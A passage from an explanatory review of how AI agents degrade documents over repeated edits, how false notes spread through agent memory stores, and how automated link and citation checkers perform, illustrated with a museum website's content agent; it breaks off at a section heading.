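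The average scores decline smoothly, but a single document might come through several round trips almost intact and then lose 30 points in the next. Laban and colleagues defined a *critical failure* as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip, and found that these failures account for about 80% of the total damage. Over ten round trips, at least one occurred in 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2% of GPT 5.4's. Stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later.

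In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times, and the notes gradually became less useful for assigning diagnostic codes. That result is an average over many notes, so each damaged note could still have lost its details all at once.

The type of damage depended on the model. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, at least 70% of the loss came from missing content. For the two Claude 4.6 models, only 22% to 27% did, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. Wrong content may be harder for an editor to notice than missing content, because a page with a wrong price looks as complete as it did before, while a page with missing content is shorter.

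Models also have trouble detecting this damage. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how well edited documents matched the originals. When the two were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the domain programs' scores.

### Why the losses don't compound at a constant rate

It is tempting to treat the loss in the first round trip as a fixed error rate. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip, so if it lost the same share every time, it would keep

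$$0.943^{10}\approx 0.556,$$

or 55.6%, after ten. The measured score was 71.5%. In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4 still had 58.7% after 50 round trips, when a constant rate would have left about 5%. The same calculation overestimates the ten-trip loss for all 19 models.

Dividing each of GPT 5.4's scores by the one before shows that its rate of loss fell, from 5.7% in the first round trip to 3.2% in the fifth and 0.8% in the tenth.

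One likely reason is that some documents are more fragile than others. Imagine that half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% of what is left in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, as measured. After ten, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.886^{10}\approx 0.649.$$

That is well above 55.6%, even though no document's own rate changed. The average loss slows because documents with lower loss rates make up a growing share of what remains.

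The critical failures fit this explanation. They occurred in 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs during the first round trip. If every run had faced the same risk on every round trip, about 78% would have had at least one critical failure by the tenth, but only 55.2% did. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain documents or tasks.

Repeated tasks also slowed the decline. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1 after repeating a single task ten times, compared with 66.9 after varied tasks on the same documents. (The paper's text gives 88.5 for the single task, but its table lists that figure for 16 interactions.) Repeating an edit did relatively little further damage, while new types of edit introduced new types of error. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different tasks per document would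 have caused larger losses than they reported.

Damage isn't always permanent. GPT 5.4's losses added up to 32.7 points per run, but its final score was only 28.5 points below the original. Later edits apparently restored some of what earlier ones broke.

The certainty shifts that Belem and colleagues measured didn't occur at a constant rate either. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the still-unchanged radiology sentences more certain in each rewrite, it would have changed 67% of all the sentences after five rewrites, rather than the 40% they measured.

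An average content loss of 3% could mean that every page loses 3% or that one page in eleven loses a third. In the first case, an editor who read a few pages at random would see the problem. In the second, those pages would probably look fine, and the editor might conclude that the agent was safe.

### From the benchmark to a content pipeline

A museum page that changes once a week will pass 20 edits in less than five months, but it would be wrong to expect the page to have lost a quarter of its content by then.

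The benchmark's edits were much larger than updating opening hours or a single parking charge. Splitting a ledger into several files and merging them again, for example, involves every entry. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 scored lower on tasks that restructured the whole document than on tasks that made local changes, although the correlations were weak. A content agent also tends to repeat the same few kinds of edit, which is closer to the repeated-task test, where GPT 5.4 lost 13 points rather than 33.

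Another difference is that the test edits had to be reversible. This allowed Laban and colleagues to measure the damage, but it ruled out ordinary edits such as deleting an old notice. Each score also covered both an edit and its reversal, so they could not tell which had caused a loss. If both were equally harmful, GPT 5.4 would have lost about 2.9% per edit in the first round trip. A museum would rarely need to reverse an edit, because it has no reason to restore last year's prices.

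The independent sessions are more realistic, since scheduled agents often start each run afresh. But a content agent can also compare the page with its sources, which the benchmark didn't allow. If an edit damages the Thursday closing time, the agent can catch the mistake on the next run by checking the staff notice. It can't check the width of the lift door this way if nobody ever put it in a staff notice. An error like that could last for years, and the agent may also copy it into its own notes.

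In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warned against treating the test's simple harness as typical of commercial systems. It argued that such systems can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight, but did not report measurements of the reduction.

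Some later work supports that argument. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), an agent revised 24 research papers containing planted errors. About three of the errors remained in each paper without any checks, but none remained when a program checked the paper at each edit. The result applies only to errors that the program could detect, and a program that recalculates figures wouldn't detect that "may" had become "is".

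In other ways, the content agent's task can be harder than the benchmark. Company manuals and wikis can be far longer than the benchmark's documents, and GPT 5.4's results suggest that length makes repeated editing riskier. Staff notices are also often vaguer than the benchmark's complete and precise instructions, which leaves more room for a wrong edit.

The scores are from April 2026. GPT 4o, in its November 2024 version, scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Between those releases, GPT 5 scored slightly lower than the older GPT 4.1. All 19 models predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, which may well do better. The gain from GPT 4o to GPT 5.4 is too large to treat 71.5 as a current figure, but it doesn't establish what a newer model would score.

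Evidence on slightly newer models is mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the latest releases weren't always more restrained than their predecessors. When Belem and colleagues had Opus 4.7 paraphrase radiology sentences, it changed the certainty of 27% of them, compared with 29% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A museum can test its own agent instead of relying on these figures. It can give the agent a copy of the visitor page and a notice that changes one price, then use ordinary software to list every other word that changed. Repeating the test on 50 copies would show how often the agent causes serious damage, and running it on the longest pages would show whether page length affects the damage. If the agent regenerates whole pages, the list will probably be long, and someone will have to read it to find the changes that altered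 the meaning.

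## Agents that read back what they wrote earlier

Suppose the museum's agent misreads the car park's tariff, puts €3 an hour on the visitor page and records that figure in its notes. A month later, while updating the page for school groups, it searches its notes for the parking charge, finds €3 and uses it there too. It then adds a note that both pages agree on €3. The figure now appears on two pages and in two notes, all because of one misreading.

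The agent has stored a conclusion, retrieved it as evidence and based another conclusion on it. As in the deep research systems, the later steps are faithful to their input, so comparing their output with that input would not reveal the original error. An assistant that starts each chat afresh could also misread the tariff, but it would repeat the error only if it misread the tariff again.

### The LLM wiki

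In spring 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed the *LLM wiki*, a design built around such notes. A model reads each source once, compiles it into linked pages and answers later questions from those pages, whereas many systems search the raw documents again for every question. Nous Research's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki* documents a version included with the company's agent software. A person chooses the sources and directs the analysis, while the agent summarises, cross-references and files the material and keeps the pages consistent.

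*Knowledge Compounding* (Wen and Ku, 2026) describes a version that does part of this work on a schedule. The system, Qing Claw, takes in new material and checks the wiki daily, and merges pages weekly. When the wiki can't answer a question, the system searches the web and adds what it finds to the wiki. Wen and Ku consider this write-back essential, but did not find it in any of the four other open-source versions they reviewed.

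Wen and Ku tested the system on a manual of about 65,000 characters for a program called OpenClaw. The model first compiled it into one summary, three pages on people and things, and five on concepts. They then asked four related questions. The first used 12,000 tokens and produced a new summary page, and the second used only 3,000 because that page already contained the answer. They restarted the system and repeated the second question. This time the system rated the wiki insufficient, searched the web and added five facts, using 28,000 tokens. The last question, about what OpenClaw's developer did before joining OpenAI, used 4,000 because the newly expanded page contained the answer.

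The total was 47,000 tokens. Wen and Ku estimate that reading the whole manual every time would have taken about 305,000, and ordinary retrieval of a few passages 13,600. In their 30-day projection, the wiki never used fewer tokens than ordinary retrieval. They argue that the extra tokens are worthwhile because the pages remain after the questions are answered, can still be used with a different model, and become more valuable as the wiki grows.

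Their model of that growth tracks the *coverage* $H_i$, the share of what task $i$ requires that the wiki can already supply:

$$H_{i+1}=H_i+\alpha\,(1-H_i)\,p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the task falls outside what the wiki covers, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the system then fills. Neither can be negative, so coverage never falls. The equation has no term for wrong or outdated pages, so they also count as coverage. This matters for the fourth question, which the system answered by opening a single wiki file. If one of the facts it had just copied from the web had been false, the system would have repeated it without checking the source again.

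### Errors in stored notes

Tests of agent memory suggest that errors often enter when the agent writes a note, before it reads anything back. *HaluMem* (2025) tests three stages separately: extracting facts from a conversation, updating the stored facts, and answering questions from them. This shows where errors begin, which a test of the answers alone would not. Each of its two datasets has about 15,000 stored facts and 3,500 questions. The memory systems tended to introduce and accumulate errors in the first two stages, and these errors carried over into the answers.

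*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a bookkeeping task in which agents had to record who paid for what. Most often they left transactions out, but they also entered some twice and invented others. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a payment for a sandwich that nobody in the conversation had mentioned, and no real payment matched the entry's payer and amount. An agent that later read only the ledger would have had no reason to doubt the entry.

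*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that false or contradictory notes can compound as an agent keeps retrieving and reasoning from them. It adds a test of whether a memory system detects such conflicts, which earlier benchmarks had not covered. Measuring how far a falsehood spreads over many rounds requires a different test, in which the agent repeatedly writes notes and reads them back.

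### A store that only grows

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *RevGuard*, did this with invented facts in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. The best-known earlier example of such a loop is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare content and variety. Later research found that collapse is avoidable if generated data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

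Each run concerned one invented figure, such as the revenue of a made-up company called Baldrix Holdings, so no model could have learned it in training. The store started with ten records. In the main test, one of them gave the true figure and nine gave a figure with one digit changed. At every step, the software prompted the model with eight randomly drawn records and a plain question about the figure, then added the model's answer to the store. The prompt contained no warning about errors, and the software never removed a record. After 150 steps, the store held 160 records.

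Let $f$ be the share of records in the store that are false, and $k$ the number of records the agent retrieves at each step, here eight. If $j$ of the retrieved records are false, the *copy function* $\gamma(j/k)$ is the chance that the agent writes a false answer. Chen and colleagues measured this function by counting the answers in their runs, rather than assuming its shape. The table gives their results for five small open models, and the share of each model's 44 runs that ended with at least half the records in the store false.

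| Model | 4 of 8 false | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs ending mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 4% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 40% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 31% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 33% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 68% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All the models copied more as the number of false records rose. A false answer therefore makes another false answer more likely, because it raises the share of false records in later draws. A true answer has the opposite effect.

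Two of Gemma's runs show how quickly this can make similar runs diverge. In both, seven of the eight records drawn at the first step were false. In one run, the model gave the true figure anyway. After 20 steps, only about a third of the store was false. By the end, the model had written the true figure 148 times out of 150, and the store was 7% false. In the other run, the model began with the false figure and never wrote the true one. It repeated the planted falsehood 146 times and made up new wrong figures the other four times, and the store ended 99% false.

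### Why the average misleads

Of all 220 runs, only eight ended with between about 31% and about 51% of the store false. Another 39 ended below that range, with an average of 16% false, and 173 ended above it, with an average of 95%.

As with the damage to edited documents, the average describes few of the individual cases. It was 79% over all runs, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it. The median was 98%, and 150 runs ended within ten points of that, so the median can describe the typical outcome, though it hides the stores that recovered.

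Having one true and one false figure isn't enough to produce the split. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a program that wrote the falsehood 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false. The middle of the range was empty only when the chance of copying depended on the records.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome. Checking after 30 steps was no more accurate. Chen and colleagues can't explain why the outcome was predictable so early. They first attributed it to the small size of the store at the beginning, when each new record counts for more, but they calculated that a run could still have gone either way for the first 49 steps.

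The copy rates in the table also don't explain the results of another test, in which Gemma started with only one false record out of ten and half of its 20 runs still ended mostly false. With copy rates of around 3%, that should almost never happen. One possible reason is that the models favoured the true figure on some topics and the false one on others. A run that goes false soon draws eight false records every time, so the table's columns for mixed draws come mainly from runs that were recovering. In the main test, the topic and its planted figure accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model for only 6%.

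Larger models did no better. All 20 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs and 14 of 20 GPT-4o runs ended mostly false, a combined rate of 85%. An overview figure in the paper gives 78.6% for these two models, but that number matches the rate for the five small models (173 of 220 runs). Both larger models are now old, and results from two models are weak evidence about current ones.

### When a rare falsehood spreads

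Most stores start with few errors, so the more practical question is whether a rare falsehood spreads or dies out. With $n$ records in the store, one step changes the false share on average by about

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)-f}{n},$$

where $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the copy function averaged over the possible draws. The false share tends to rise if new records are false more often than existing ones.

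When falsehoods are rare, a draw of $k$ records contains one with a probability of about $kf$ and hardly ever contains two. New records are therefore false at a rate of about $kf\,\gamma(1/k)$, which exceeds $f$ when

$$\gamma(1/k)>\frac{1}{k}.$$

If the museum agent draws eight records at a time, the share of false notes grows when it repeats the falsehood in more than 12.5% of the draws that include a false note. For example, if 2% of its notes are false, roughly 16% of its draws will include a false note. If the agent repeats the falsehood in one of eight such draws, about 2% of its new notes will be false, so the share stays the same.

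Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts from Wikidata, a public database, each giving the capital of a place. The planted falsehood was another real capital. For each run, they predicted whether the false share would end above or below its starting point of 10% by comparing the 12.5% threshold with the model's copy rate when it had drawn a single false record. The prediction was right in 353 of 360 runs.

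That is less impressive than it sounds. The copy rate came from the same run whose outcome it was meant to predict, so nobody could have made the forecast in advance. Also, based on the paper's reported rates, only about 19 runs ended mostly false, so someone who always predicted a decline could have been right up to 341 times.

Runs on real facts were also much less likely to end mostly false. Even when nine of the ten starting records were false, only about 17% of the runs on capitals ended that way, compared with 79% for invented companies. Prior knowledge evidently helps a model resist false records. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood in 41% of cases for the capitals they knew best, 71% for those they knew least well, and 100% for the invented companies.

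A museum's Thursday hours are closer to the invented companies, since a model can't have learned a recent change in training.

### The ceiling on false records

In a store that never deletes anything, the true records from the start are still there at the end. This limits how false the store can become. Suppose it begins with $n_0$ records, of which $m_0$ are false. The agent then runs for $T$ steps and writes $w$ records at each, and someone adds $R$ verified records. In the worst case, everything the agent writes is false, so

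$$f_{\max}=\frac{m_0+Tw}{n_0+Tw+R}.$$

In the main test, $T$ was 150, $w$ was 1 and $R$ was 0, which gives a ceiling of 159/160, or 99.4%. Two of the first 15 runs reached this ceiling, and two more finished one record below it. With 15 verified records, the ceiling falls to 159/175, or 91%.

Suppose the museum's store has 100 notes, 10 of them false, and the agent adds one note a night for 50 nights. If no verified notes are added, the false share could reach at most 60/150, or 40%. If the web editor adds 20 verified notes, the maximum falls to 60/170, or about 35%. To guarantee that the false share stays at or below its original 10%, the editor would have to add 450 verified notes, or nine for every note the agent writes. The formula gives the worst case, not a forecast, but a modest number of verified notes lowers that worst case only slightly when the agent's own notes go unchecked.

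It also means the truth becomes hard to find but does not disappear. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and had four models answer from separate draws. The models gave the true figure for 13% to 23% of items on the first try, and at least once in eight tries for 63% to 75%. A museum could easily check for conflicting notes by having its agent give the closing time from several separate draws. If the answers differ, the notes conflict. Consistent answers would prove less, because a store that is 99% false also gives them.

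### Early checks, majority checks and labels

The timing of verified records matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues added 15 verified records to stores whose records were 90% false at the start, either at the beginning of the run, evenly throughout it, or at the end. In a second test, they added 45.

| | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end | None added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 verified records: runs ending mostly false | 20% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
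| 45 verified records: runs ending mostly false | 7% | 20% | 47% | 47% |

Adding 45 records at the end was no better than adding none. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, so one run shifts it by about seven points. The benefit of early verification with 15 records was also smaller than the researchers had predicted. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a later test with 220 runs for each.

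Part of the effect is arithmetic. Adding a true record to a store of $n$ records multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$, which cuts it by about 9% in a store of ten records and by less than 1% in a store of 150. Early records also influence what the agent reads before it writes most of its own records. For the museum, this suggests checking the first few notes on a new subject carefully, before the agent builds on them, rather than waiting for an annual review.

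Chen and colleagues also tried a consistency check, which admitted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. The check helped or did no harm when most of the stored records were true at the start. It made things worse when most were false, because it rejected correct answers that disagreed with the false majority. In a follow-up on mostly false stores, false records made up an average of 73%, 75% and 93% of the final store for three models without the check, and more than 99% for all three with it.

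This check was deliberately simple, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that better ones fail the same way. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes testing whether the model is consistent with itself before a fact enters memory. One of its benchmarks presents the check with 1,000 correct facts and 1,000 altered ones, each with a changed number, a swapped name, a negation or an added contradiction. It measures how many of the admitted facts are wrong and how many correct ones the check admits. These measures are useful for a single round of filtering, but they don't show how the same check would perform months later, after the agent has written most of the evidence itself.

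The third measure was *provenance*, a record of where each statement came from. Labelling the records by origin lowered the number of runs that ended mostly false for only two of the five models, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to make models less likely to repeat falsehoods. One model's copy rate fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Labels helped reliably only when they matched the truth. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they carried no information, the results were closer to those with misleading labels than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate labels.

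The label "written by the agent" would not separate true notes from false ones in the museum's store, because many of the agent's notes are correct. A label like "copied from the ticketing system on 3 November" is more promising, provided the ticketing system is usually right. Either label could still help an editor trace an error, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Ranked search, and stores that replace records

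The experiments drew records at random, whereas most real systems rank them by similarity to the question. Chen and colleagues tested ranked search with two models, and the initial majority prevailed almost every time. When one starting record in ten was false, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% with random draws to 3% with ranked search. When nine in ten were false, it rose from 93% to 100%. In a preliminary check, ranked search had returned the same eight records on 59 steps in a row, so new answers never got into the evidence.

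Ranking records by their similarity to the question can't separate correct ones from incorrect ones here, because the question doesn't contain the answer. "How late is the museum open on Thursdays?" is equally similar to a note that gives 19:00 and one that gives 21:00. When Chen and colleagues applied two methods that compare words or groups of letters, all the records on the topic tied, and the methods returned the eight oldest. That is a very poor rule for an agent that is supposed to notice changes. Putting the newest records first would help with outdated notes, but not with a recent mistake.

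The results also depend on the store keeping every entry, whereas on a published page the new closing time replaces the old one. Chen and colleagues cite *RoMeRL*, a 2026 paper by another group, which analyses memories whose entries the agent can overwrite. In such a memory, the share of wrong entries can settle at a long-run level instead of moving to one of two extremes.

A simple version shows why. Suppose that in every run, each correct entry has a 1% chance of becoming wrong and each wrong one has a 9% chance of being put right. If these chances stay fixed, the share of wrong entries approaches

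$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.09}=10\%,$$

whether the store starts out clean or entirely false. Halving the rate of new errors would lower the level to about 5%. But the ceiling no longer applies, because overwriting a true entry can remove the only copy. With a page that the agent rewrites and a log that it only adds to, the museum has both kinds of store, and the agent may use either one to check the other.

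An agent must also recognise that an entry is out of date before it can replace it. In *STALE*, another 2026 study that Chen and colleagues cite, the best models noticed that a stored memory was no longer valid only about 55% of the time. *Belief Memory*, also from 2026, instead stores several candidate conclusions with a probability for each and retrieves them together. Chen and colleagues leave open whether accumulating false notes would simply raise the probability of the false conclusion.

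The researchers had to plant falsehoods to trace each error, so the tests don't measure how often such loops occur in real stores. The test agents could also read only their own store and any verified records the researchers added, while the museum's agent can check some of its facts against the staff notices.

### Entrenched entries

In a wiki, an old entry has a further advantage because other pages come to depend on it. Miteski (2026), in *Memory as Metabolism*, calls the result *entrenchment*. The more pages refer to an entry, the more a system that favors consistency will protect it. If contradicting evidence arrives one item at a time, and the system compares each item with the existing wiki, it will set each one aside as an outlier. The system can reject ten corrections this way, even if they would have been convincing together.

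Miteski proposes delaying the judgement. New items go into a buffer after a quick check for obvious rubbish, and the system integrates them in batches, perhaps nightly or weekly. It compares the new items with one another before comparing them with the wiki. Three items that support each other can outweigh a well-connected entry that would have outweighed any one of them alone. A group that isn't yet strong enough stays available as a minority view until later evidence settles the matter.

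Miteski has published a design but no experiments. The design is for personal wikis, which are meant to serve one user over many years rather than to track objective truth. A museum would need different rules, because one notice from the facilities manager should normally be enough to change the Thursday hours, and waiting for two more would leave visitors with the wrong time. Miteski does allow for trusted sources whose evidence counts for more on its own.

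A second proposal is a periodic audit of the most protected entries. The system temporarily removes an entry, reruns questions that used to rely on it and compares the answers. If they get worse, the system restores the entry. If they stay the same, the entry loses some of its protection, and if they improve, the system archives it. Miteski acknowledges that the sensitivity of such an audit is an open problem.

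The audit seems better at finding useless entries than false ones. If a wrong note about the car park conflicts with a correct one, removing it might improve the answers, as long as someone can tell which answers are better. But if the only note on the lift door gives the wrong width, removing it leaves the agent unable to answer questions about the door, so the audit would probably restore it.

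## Automated checks before a revision is published

Suppose the museum's agent drafts the sentence "Parking next door costs €5 an hour", with a link to the operator's price list. Before the website publishes it, the pipeline can check whether the linked page exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether the *diff* (the list of what the revision adds, removes or changes) includes anything else, and whether the new price contradicts another page. If a check fails or gives no clear result, the pipeline can leave the old text in place. Ordinary code can do some of these checks. The others need a *checker*, usually another language model, which can pass a false sentence or block a true one.

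### Does the cited page exist?

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues, who counted the broken and invented links described earlier, also released urlhealth, a tool for correcting such links. It requests each address and classifies it as live, dead, probably invented, or unknown. Three models answered 435 expert-written questions with access to the tool, so they could test their own links and replace the ones that failed.

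| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Unknown, among all links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The tool marks a link as unknown when a site blocks automated visits, charges for access or doesn't respond in time. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about 2% of Claude's links would be dead but marked as unknown, more than the 0.8% the tool confirmed as dead.

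The link-checking tool also helps only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were broken. A content pipeline can avoid publishing broken links by using code to hold back any revision with a link that failed the check.

A working link is weak evidence that the linked page supports the claim. Some sites return their home page in place of a deleted one, and a simple check counts that link as working. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test report that the researchers deliberately filled with errors. In it, 98.4% of the links worked, but the linked pages supported only 18.4% of the claims.

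### Does the page support the sentence?

Leung and colleagues used their report to test eight models as checkers. One claim in the report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook covers the topic but defines the series as infinite, so a checker should reject the claim. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of supported claims a checker accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the models, even though Claude cost about 50 times as much per decision.

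An F1 score also doesn't show how strict a checker is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five checkers on identical output from research agents. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the checker. On scientific claims labelled by people, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, so a museum that used it might block most of its correct updates.

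Goo and colleagues propose setting the cut-off from examples. People label some citations as unsupported, and the checker scores how well each source seems to support its claim. With $n$ such scores sorted from lowest to highest, and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 99 labelled examples of unsupported citations and a tolerance for missing 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. The pipeline flags every new citation that scores at or below it. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported citations, provided they resemble the labelled examples. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor checker can meet it by flagging many good citations.

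Checking a revision is easier if the agent has to copy out the passage it relies on. Code can then confirm that the passage appears on the page, and the checker only has to compare one sentence with one short quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* examines this format for clinical claims. Its 2026 test compared a checking model with two human annotators on 70 pairs of claims and quotations. The model agreed with one annotator on 91% of the pairs and with the other on 89%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%.

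All these checkers predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, so newer ones may score higher.

### Linking every claim to its evidence

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) extends this idea to whole reports. It proposes *claim-level auditability*, which requires every claim to link to specific evidence and to take far less effort to check than to produce. The system stores sources, reasoning steps and claims in a graph whose connections are labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". For the parking charge, the graph would connect the museum's sentence to one line of the operator's price list and also keep the travel blog that gives a different price.

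Four measures show how well a system does this. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim. Provenance soundness is the share of citations that hold up:

$$PSnd=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(c,s)\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{I}[v(c,s)>\tau],$$

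where $\mathcal{P}$ contains every pair of a claim $c$ and a source $s$ it cites, $v$ is the strength of support from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum strength required.

Code can calculate coverage by following the links. Soundness is harder to calculate because a model has to estimate $v$, so the result will depend on the model as much as Goo and colleagues' figures did. The proposal is a position paper, supported more by argument than by measurement. Its most practical suggestion is to check claims during writing and block unverified ones before later sentences build on them. Many research agents already have a reviewer, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that it often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it confirms that the text is consistent without noticing when the evidence is wrong.

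### Edits outside the task, and contradictions

Code can check which parts of a page a revision changes without interpreting the text. If the agent must name the passage it will change before it writes, code can reject a revision that changes anything else. This would stop an update to parking charges from also changing the lift door width listed on the same page, but it can't show whether the new charge is right.

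*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this check in LLM-Wiki, a system from Tencent's WeChat based on Karpathy's design. After each batch of documents, the system looks for seven types of error and records any it finds in a file called the Error Book. The last column gives each type's share of the recorded errors, as a range across four wikis.

| Error | How the system finds it | Share of recorded errors |
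|---|---|---|
| Link to a page that doesn't exist | Code compares links with the stored files | 29.1–63.8% |
| Missing section, such as facts or sources | Code compares the page with a template | 2.1–9.1% |
| Badly formatted source reference | Code looks for a set pattern | 18.9–28.5% |
| Overwritten page that the update hadn't selected | Code compares the selected and changed pages | 2.4–3.6% |
| Index that doesn't match the files | Code compares the two | 2.2–10.9% |
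| Fact that the cited source doesn't support | A model compares the page with its source | 5.8–12.7% |
| Contradiction between related pages | A consistency check on a sample of pages | 1.9–7.3% |

Code can detect the first five types, which make up between 80% and 92% of the recorded errors. Its share of all the errors in a wiki may be lower, because the table leaves out errors the checks missed, and unsupported facts are much easier to miss than broken links. The overwriting check also works on whole pages, so if the update selected the visitor page, the model could corrupt the lift door's width there without triggering the check.

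For each error, the Error Book records a cause and a rule to prevent it, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index. The system adds these rules to the prompt for later batches and closes an entry once a recheck shows that the error is gone. Code repairs structural errors after every batch, and a model periodically rewrites pages that contain factual errors. Removing the Error Book lowered the F1 score of answers based on the wiki by 3.4 to 4.0 points on three benchmarks. That test removed the rules and the repairs together, so it doesn't separate their effects, and it measured the answers rather than the accuracy of the pages.

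A correct update to one page usually creates a contradiction with another. When the visitor page changes to €5, it contradicts the school groups page until somebody updates that too. A pipeline that rejected every update that caused a contradiction would keep old prices in place. One that chose the value found on most pages could entrench false records, as Chen and colleagues' consistency check did. It is safer to flag the contradicting pages for review.

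### When to leave the old text in place

An abstention rule tells the pipeline when to publish nothing. Suppose a draft is correct with probability $p$, publishing a false draft costs $c_w$, and holding back a correct one costs $c_o$. Publishing has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{c_w}{c_w+c_o}.$$

If a wrong price does four times as much harm as a day's delay, the agent should publish only when the draft is more than 80% likely to be correct.

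The rule works only if a model's stated confidence is close to its actual accuracy. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on 1,119 academic references, some genuine and some altered or invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's differed by about 30, so a threshold of "80% sure" would be close to useless for Gemini.

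Even without a probability estimate, an unfinished check should count as undecided rather than passed. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test on legal briefs, 36.7% of the errors the best agent missed were ones it hadn't checked before reaching its 30-step limit. Failing to find a source in one place should also count as undecided. Some genuine court citations in the same test were missing from the main database. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of these as invented, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. Kim and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a person and flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with the record.

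### Most flags can be false alarms

If 40 of 1,000 drafts (4%) are false, a checker that misses 20% of false drafts catches 32 and lets 8 through, or 0.8% of all drafts. If it also flags 5% of the 960 good drafts, the editor has 80 flagged drafts to read, and 48 of them are fine. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the checker is right about 95% of good drafts and 80% of false ones, because good drafts are much more common.

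Real checkers can do worse. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references but also flagged 16.1% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were bad, about one in ten of its flags would be right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would be about one in six, but that model missed more than half of the bad references. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70.2% of the genuine references, so it might save an editor little reading. *CiteAudit* (2026) found a similar trade-off. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms but missed more bad references, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most but flagged many genuine ones.

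Giving a checker a lookup tool didn't solve this. With one, Sonnet 4.6 caught 99.0% of the bad references but also flagged 43.1% of the genuine ones, often because a single database had no record of them. A better design ran code first and sent only the undecided references to the model. It also caught 99.0% of the bad references, but flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. At the same 2% rate of bad references, about one flag in three would be correct. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the code alongside their test.

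Recent sources can cause more false alarms. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Such a checker would suit a content agent badly, since the agent's job is to report recent changes. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost no such rise, but Kim and colleagues can't rule out that the newer papers were in both models' training data.

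### Checkers with the same blind spot

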